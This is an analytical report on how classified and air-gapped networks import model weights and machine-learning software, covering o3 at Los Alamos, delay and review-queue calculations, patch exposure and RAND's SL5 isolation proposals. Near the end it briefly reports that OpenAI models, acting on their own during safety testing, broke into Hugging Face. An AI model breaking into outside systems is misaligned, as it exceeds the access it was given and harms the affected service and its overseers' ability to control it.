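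Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by Joshua Keating, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security to deliver the weights of o3, carried in locked metal briefcases. This was in effect an import on removable media. The usual controls on such imports protect the network, but the armed guards protected the weights, which a thief could use to run the model without OpenAI's permission.

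It is less clear whether anyone carried the weights into a classified network. Vox reports that researchers first used Venado for a wide range of science, and that the laboratory moved it to a secure network in August for weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, already describes the computer as moving to a classified network. The move may have begun in the spring and ended in August. If the weights were installed by then, the laboratory imported them by moving the whole computer.

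Moving the whole computer avoids having to get a large checkpoint through a guard, but a laboratory can't do it every month. After the move, the computer holds classified data and can't simply go back to the open side for its next update. The move also cut off several research projects that had been using Venado. Vox gives this as one big reason for two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified science, which the laboratory planned to introduce in the summer of 2026.

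Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on the classified network for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The weights had reached Los Alamos between 15 and 45 days after OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, so the delivery alone might have met a 30-day target. The announcement of classified use came 134 days after the release. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, so the reasoning model the laboratory called its "latest" was no longer the company's newest.

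The laboratory spent some of those 134 days moving the computer, as it had always planned, so a model sent to a machine already on a classified network could be ready sooner. The public accounts don't give the size of the files, the scans they went through or the time the installation took, and they don't mention a second delivery. Keating visited in January 2026 and wrote only about o3, although the laboratory could have updated the model without announcing it.

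### Finished models and daily research

Nearly all of these reports concern finished models, which come from one supplier as a planned delivery, with software the supplier has already tested with the model. If each of the eight companies delivered a new model every 30 days, the Pentagon would receive about 97 a year. That would require a lot of testing, but few enough transfers for couriers to handle.

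Researchers need smaller files from many publishers, often at short notice, and may not know which ones until an experiment fails. Venado's main processors, for example, use the Arm design, so its users need different Python wheels from those built for ordinary x86 servers, and a delivery of model weights does not include them.

A deployed model can also be hard to use for research. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API access. Without an API, a researcher can't write a program that sends the model thousands of test questions and scores the answers. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, but Harper cites an earlier statement that staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform. Both statements could be true if users can build simple agents with the platform's own tools but can't connect the models to their own programs.

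Researchers who want to retrain a model or study its internal workings need the weights, which a chat service doesn't provide. The May agreements might help, since NVIDIA publishes the weights of many of its models. But retraining also requires PyTorch and its many dependencies, which have to be imported separately and stay compatible with one another.

A capable model inside the network might slightly reduce imports. It can write small utilities that researchers would otherwise request as packages, and can help adapt code to the older library versions on a mirror. It is unlikely to replace a GPU library of hundreds of megabytes, and the code it writes still needs review.

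Computing power limits both kinds of work. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told the September conference that neither the department nor industry had enough. Stanley wanted staff to choose models of the right size for each task. On a classified network with few GPUs, a new frontier model may need the same machines as research, so faster imports of finished models could leave researchers with less capacity for experiments.

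Deployments of finished models are therefore weak evidence that researchers can get the software they need. Lawrence Livermore copies its package cache to a classified network about every weekday morning. This is the closest public example of a daily supply, though it involves no frontier model.

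## Calculating whether imports can keep pace with machine learning research

Classified sites do not appear to publish how long their researchers wait for a package. Estimating the wait requires four inputs: the group's weekly load, the import cycle, the processing time and the share of requests that fail. Outsiders have to guess most of these, though a site could use its own records. Varying the guesses shows which inputs matter most.

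### A research group's weekly load

PyTorch's page on PyPI lists 28 files for version 2.15.0, totaling 9.0 gigabytes. An enclave with one kind of machine needs only one of them. The Linux file for x86 processors is 539 megabytes, and the GPU libraries are separate downloads. In the forum thread *Pytorch install is that large?*, a user measured about 5 gigabytes of new files after one installation, and someone replied that about 2.3 gigabytes was normal. Files take up more space once unpacked, so the earlier estimate of 3 gigabytes for the whole download still seems reasonable.

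Training containers are larger, typically 10 to 20 gigabytes, according to *The Disconnected Pipeline* (Ober, 2025), a practitioner's guide to building AI on isolated networks. They can also grow quickly from one version to the next. PyTorch's official image went from 2.76 gigabytes in version 1.12.1 to 5.29 gigabytes in version 1.13.0, according to the thread *CUDA dependency make Docker Image bloated*.

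Using 2024 figures, Ober allows about 3 terabytes for the checkpoints of ten leading language models and their earlier versions. Large open models have since grown. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so its weights take up roughly a terabyte at one byte per parameter.

The table shows a plausible week for 40 researchers who each request a new library every four weeks. Ober says a standard AI environment has more than 300 dependencies. If each had a new release once a month, about 70 updates would arrive every week. Nightly builds are test versions that developers publish every day.

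| Import | Amount per week | Items to review | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New libraries | 10 requests of 20 wheels | 200 | 4 |
| Updates to packages already inside | 70 wheels | 70 | 1 |
| PyTorch nightly builds | 5 wheels | 5 | 2.7 |
| Training containers | 2 images | 2 | 30 |
| Large checkpoint | 1 model | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 278 | about 1,038 |

The checkpoint accounts for 96 percent of the bytes but less than half a percent of the items, while new libraries and updates account for half a percent of the bytes and 97 percent of the items.

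A gigabit diode could carry the whole load in about 3.7 hours at lidi's fastest reliable setting, or 2 percent of the week. Without repair data, the load would take the full week only on a link of about 14 megabits per second. Reviewers reach their limit much sooner. At ten minutes per item, the load takes 46 hours to review, more than one person's working week. Ten minutes is enough to check scan results and a project's history but not to read its code.

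A group that still has internet access could measure its import needs before giving up that access. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends monitoring, with consent, which outside domains employees use. The group could use the logs to identify the services people depend on, including ones that aren't on any package list.

### How long one request takes

Let C be the import cycle in days, and L the days that scanning, approval, verification and publishing take. Let p be the chance that an attempt fails, for instance because a dependency is missing or a scanner raises a false alarm. A researcher who asks at a random moment waits C/2 days on average for the next crossing, so one attempt takes C/2 + L days. If attempts fail independently, the average number needed is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). Therefore

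mean delay = (C/2 + L)/(1 − p)

A site with weekly crossings, two days of processing and a 30 percent failure rate has a mean delay of about 7.9 days. With daily crossings, six hours of processing and a 10 percent failure rate, the mean is about 0.8 days.

A failure rate of 30 percent is easy to reach with a long dependency list. If each of 300 dependencies has a 99.9 percent chance of being present and correct, the whole set fails 26 percent of the time.

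| Site | C | L | p | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly crossings | 30 days | 5 days | 30% | 28.6 days |
| Weekly crossings | 7 days | 2 days | 30% | 7.9 days |
| Weekly, with fewer failures | 7 days | 2 days | 10% | 6.1 days |
| Weekly, with faster processing | 7 days | 0.25 days | 30% | 5.4 days |
| Daily crossings, slow processing | 1 day | 2 days | 30% | 3.6 days |
| Hourly crossings, slow processing | 1 hour | 2 days | 10% | 2.2 days |
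| Daily crossings, fast processing | 1 day | 0.25 days | 10% | 0.8 days |

The formula slightly underestimates the delay because it assumes that a retry also begins at a random moment. If processing follows the crossing and the researcher discovers the problem only when processing ends, the next crossing at the weekly site is five days away, not 3.5. Each failure then adds a full cycle, so the mean delay becomes C/2 + L + Cp/(1 − p), or 8.5 days. The simpler formula is accurate enough for comparing sites.

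The average also doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. At the weekly site, 9 percent of requests fail at least twice, and a request that fails exactly twice takes about 19.5 days. A researcher who makes 13 requests a year should expect about one delay at least this long.

Ober describes a defence laboratory where a diode carries new files across every hour and developers are only one hour behind the public internet. The average wait for an hourly crossing is 30 minutes, which leaves 30 minutes for all processing if nothing fails. Automatic scans could fit into that time, but a person could not approve every file. Ober doesn't name the laboratory, so the case at most indicates what an automated link might achieve.

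### When reviewers fall behind

The processing time L includes any time a request spends waiting for a reviewer. Let S be the average time one review takes, and ρ the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming requests use up. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, queueing theory gives

average time from arrival to decision = S/(1 − ρ)

The table applies this to one reviewer who has six hours a day for requests. Each request contains 20 files and takes 3.3 hours to review.

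| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 working days |
| 80% | 2.8 working days |
| 90% | 5.6 working days |
| 95% | 11.1 working days |

Raising the reviewer's workload from 90 to 95 percent of capacity doubles the delay. A burst of requests creates a backlog that the reviewer can clear only in spare time, which is 18 minutes a day at 95 percent. Making every review the same length would halve the time requests wait in the queue, but the delay would still rise steeply near full capacity.

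The group of 40 needs 46 hours of review a week, but one reviewer has only 30 hours available, so the backlog grows by 16 hours every week. Two reviewers sharing a queue would be busy for 77 percent of their available hours. If every request contained 20 files, they would decide each one in about 1.4 working days. If the load then grew by a fifth, the delay would nearly triple to 3.9 days.

This problem mostly disappears if people review only the files that a scanner flags. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a person would need to review about three of the 278 items each week. The site's security would then depend on how much malware the scanner misses, which the published package trials could not measure.

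### Which part of the delay matters

Different imports spend their time in different places:

| Import | Main cause of delay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Waiting for a crossing | It usually replaces a known package, so it needs little review and seldom fails |
| New library | Review and failed attempts | It brings in many unfamiliar dependencies |
| Nightly build | Waiting for a crossing | A newer build appears the next day |
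| Large checkpoint | Processing | Transfer takes hours, while approval and testing can take weeks |

Whether a delay matters depends on how soon a newer version replaces the software. PyTorch's page on PyPI lists three minor releases a year as typical, but the recent pace is faster. According to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*, version 2.12 was still in preparation in spring 2026, and 2.15 was available by early December. That is about one release every two months. A delay of 7.9 days is about 13 percent of that interval, which most research groups could tolerate.

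With weekly crossings, a group would normally receive only one nightly build in seven, and that build would already be several days old. PyTorch distributes its nightly builds from its own server, so even a full PyPI mirror would lack them. Researchers who need a feature that exists only in nightly builds are probably better off working outside the enclave until the next stable release.

Waiting can also leave a site with software that no longer supports its hardware. PyTorch's *Notice* says that version 2.14 is the last with prebuilt files for three older generations of NVIDIA GPUs, including Volta. An enclave with Volta GPUs must stay on that version or compile newer ones itself. Computing time is a small obstacle, since the first build takes 30 to 60 minutes according to PyTorch's page on PyPI. But the import team would also have to maintain the build tools and test each result, because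 PyTorch publishes no digest for files the team compiles itself.

### The cost of late patches

A published flaw stays open inside the enclave until its patch arrives and someone installs it. On average,

open flaws = new relevant flaws per day × days until the patch is in place

If three serious flaws a week affect the enclave's software, a 7.9-day delay leaves about 3.4 of them open at any time, compared with 0.4 for a 0.8-day delay. If the number of new flaws doubles, the site has to halve its delay to keep the same exposure.

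The number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to a count cited in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Hendrix and Faler attribute the increase to AI systems that find flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly release.

The 100,000 flaws work out to about 2,200 per weekly import cycle. Most are in software that any given enclave doesn't run, but staff still have to find the few that matter. Unless the site automates that work, it falls to the same people who approve imports.

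Attackers are speeding up too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations has almost doubled.

These figures do not show that classified networks became twice as dangerous, because the flaws existed before anyone found them and an attacker still has to reach the isolated machine. But attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, notes that attackers are known to exploit some flaws in remote-access software within days of a patch.

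Isolation is imperfect. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests for unintended connections to the internet, and one expert told RAND that such connections occurred about 300 times a year. It is unclear whether the figure covers one network or many. Malicious code in an import could also spread through an unpatched flaw.

On the other hand, installing every patch immediately is risky. Hendrix and Faler report outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, which suggest that the rush to patch is breaking things. If a patch breaks something at an isolated site, the site may have to wait another import cycle for the repair. A sensible policy would transfer patches for serious, reachable flaws as soon as they pass a test on a matching low-side machine, and leave the rest for the regular bundle.

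### Proposals for isolated AI development

Security researchers have proposed that AI companies isolate their most capable models in a similar way. The main concern is theft of the weights, which is a danger of exports, but the companies' researchers would need to import the same packages as researchers on a classified network.

RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 31 experts, defines five security levels. The highest, SL5, should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND compares its protection to the American standard for highly restricted Top Secret intelligence. RAND's proposals for SL5 include isolating the network completely and using only software from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical failure. RAND concluded that no company could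 reach SL5 at the time and that doing so would probably require government help.

Members of the RAND team later proposed a national programme to reach that level, in a paper for the think tank IFP. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, has published a more detailed plan. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) divides the isolated network into two parts. Inner enclaves hold the weights and run only code that staff have tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. A larger surrounding network allows experiments with code that has not been through full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges.

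Everything from outside first enters a separate staging area, where automatic tools screen it. People review all or a sample of what the tools quarantine, depending on the number of reviewers and false alarms. For most imports, this design removes the wait for human review from L. Its weakness is the screening, because Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods cannot reliably detect hostile content from sophisticated attackers. They also want companies to record which version of a detector screened each item, so that staff can scan it again when detectors improve.

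A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), suggests that security measures begin to hinder research well before full isolation. It applies a similar five-level scale to research methods and know-how, and predicts noticeable limits on flexibility from level 3 on. At that level, companies audit outside dependencies, fix their versions and copy other people's code only into separate environments. Level 4 forbids AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, and level 5 moves the most sensitive work to completely isolated networks. For researchers who rely on an outside assistant, losing it could slow work more than waiting a week for a package, unless the network has a good model of its own.

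The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted generally accepted both the need for security and the serious drawbacks of the strictest measures, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the disruption in a particular organisation. The 2024 report had likewise found that measures that would do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture were among the most controversial.

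*Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that many people in AI strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research. Researchers would have to wait for experiments and tools to be approved, and for someone to unlock their workspace after a false alarm. The essay still considers these delays a minimal burden when developing technology that could cause extreme harm.

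The essay also objects to RAND's limits on software providers. Laboratories use many packages, often maintained by individuals. A company that wrote its own replacements would have far fewer users to find their flaws, and it would need more engineers, any of whom could insert a flaw deliberately. The objection was strong when the essay appeared, a year after RAND's first report, but it is probably weaker now that a company can use AI to find flaws in its own code quickly.

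None of these proposals measures how much isolation slows research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working prototypes among the group's planned outputs, and testing them with researchers could provide some figures.

### The claim of an 80 to 90 percent loss

Ober says that development speed typically falls by 80 to 90 percent when an air gap cuts off the usual sources of software, but the white paper doesn't define development speed, describe a sample or cite a measurement. It also says that a library that takes 30 seconds to install at a start-up can take three to four weeks in a classified environment.

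That wait could produce such a large loss if each researcher needed one new library every four weeks, or 20 working days, and could do nothing useful until it arrived. A wait of three and a half weeks would take up 17.5 of those days, a loss of 88 percent. The claim could therefore be true of a site with slow manual imports and researchers who have no other work.

Both conditions are extreme. If researchers could use half the waiting time productively, the loss would fall to 44 percent. It would be at most 28 percent with the weekly site's delay of 7.9 days (about 5.6 working days), and about 3 percent at the daily site. The loss would be larger for a team that needs new libraries more often and much smaller for one that works mainly with a stable set.

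Isolation slows researchers by cutting off web searches and outside services as well as by making them wait for packages. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work at home took four hours on government systems, a slowdown of about 92 percent, but that was on an unclassified platform, so the remark doesn't support a claim about air gaps. The 80 to 90 percent figure is best treated as an experienced practitioner's estimate for a badly equipped site.

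### Remedies and the delays they reduce

The table shows what each remedy could do for the weekly site.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Illustrative effect on mean delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily crossings | C | 7.9 to 3.6 days | Daily staff time, or approval of a link |
| Pre-approved sources | L | 7.9 to 5.4 days | Attackers may compromise a trusted source |
| Automated release of files that raise no alarm | L and the review queue | 7.9 to 5.4 days | Nobody checks the malware that scanners miss |
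| Larger mirror | Number of requests | 7.9 to 0.8 days, if 90% of requests are already inside | More files to scan and store |
| Development outside, with periodic imports | p and the number of requests | 7.9 to 6.1 days for each import | Unsuitable for work that needs classified data throughout |
| Fewer dependencies | p and the review load | 7.4 to 6.1 days, for a cut from 300 to 100 | More code to write and maintain inside |

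The larger mirror looks best because most researchers would not wait at all. If it already holds the packages for 90% of requests, the average delay is 0.79 days, the same as at the site with daily crossings and fast processing. But the other 10% of requests still take 7.9 days, and they probably include the newest libraries. Copying all of PyPI is also wasteful because, as velodex points out, almost nobody will ever install most of it. A mirror of widely used machine learning packages, chosen from request records, might achieve much of the same reduction in delay.

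Approving sources in advance has become harder to justify. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face in July. A site that automatically accepted every file from Hugging Face would have had to reconsider that rule at once. It could instead approve particular publishers and require evidence of how they built each file. But PyPI shows no provenance records for any of the 28 files in PyTorch 2.15.0, one of the packages researchers need most, so the import team can compare digests but can't use PyPI to confirm which build system produced each file.

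Developing software outside the classified network works well when the project can tolerate a long update cycle. Ober describes a chip factory whose central research team builds and signs containers on a networked server, then sends updated models to the factory every month on Blu-ray discs. The team finds missing packages before sending the discs, so the factory receives a finished system. Researchers whose data is classified could similarly write programs outside and test them on artificial data, but they would discover some problems only when they ran the programs on the real data.

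Switching to daily crossings saves the weekly site more time than any other single change to C, L or p. Cutting processing from two days to six hours then reduces the mean from 3.6 days to 1.1, and reducing failures from 30 to 10 percent saves another six hours. Reducing failures matters more than faster processing at a site that can't cross more than once a month. The same reduction saves more than six days per request there, and may require little more than a test machine on the low side that matches the ones inside.
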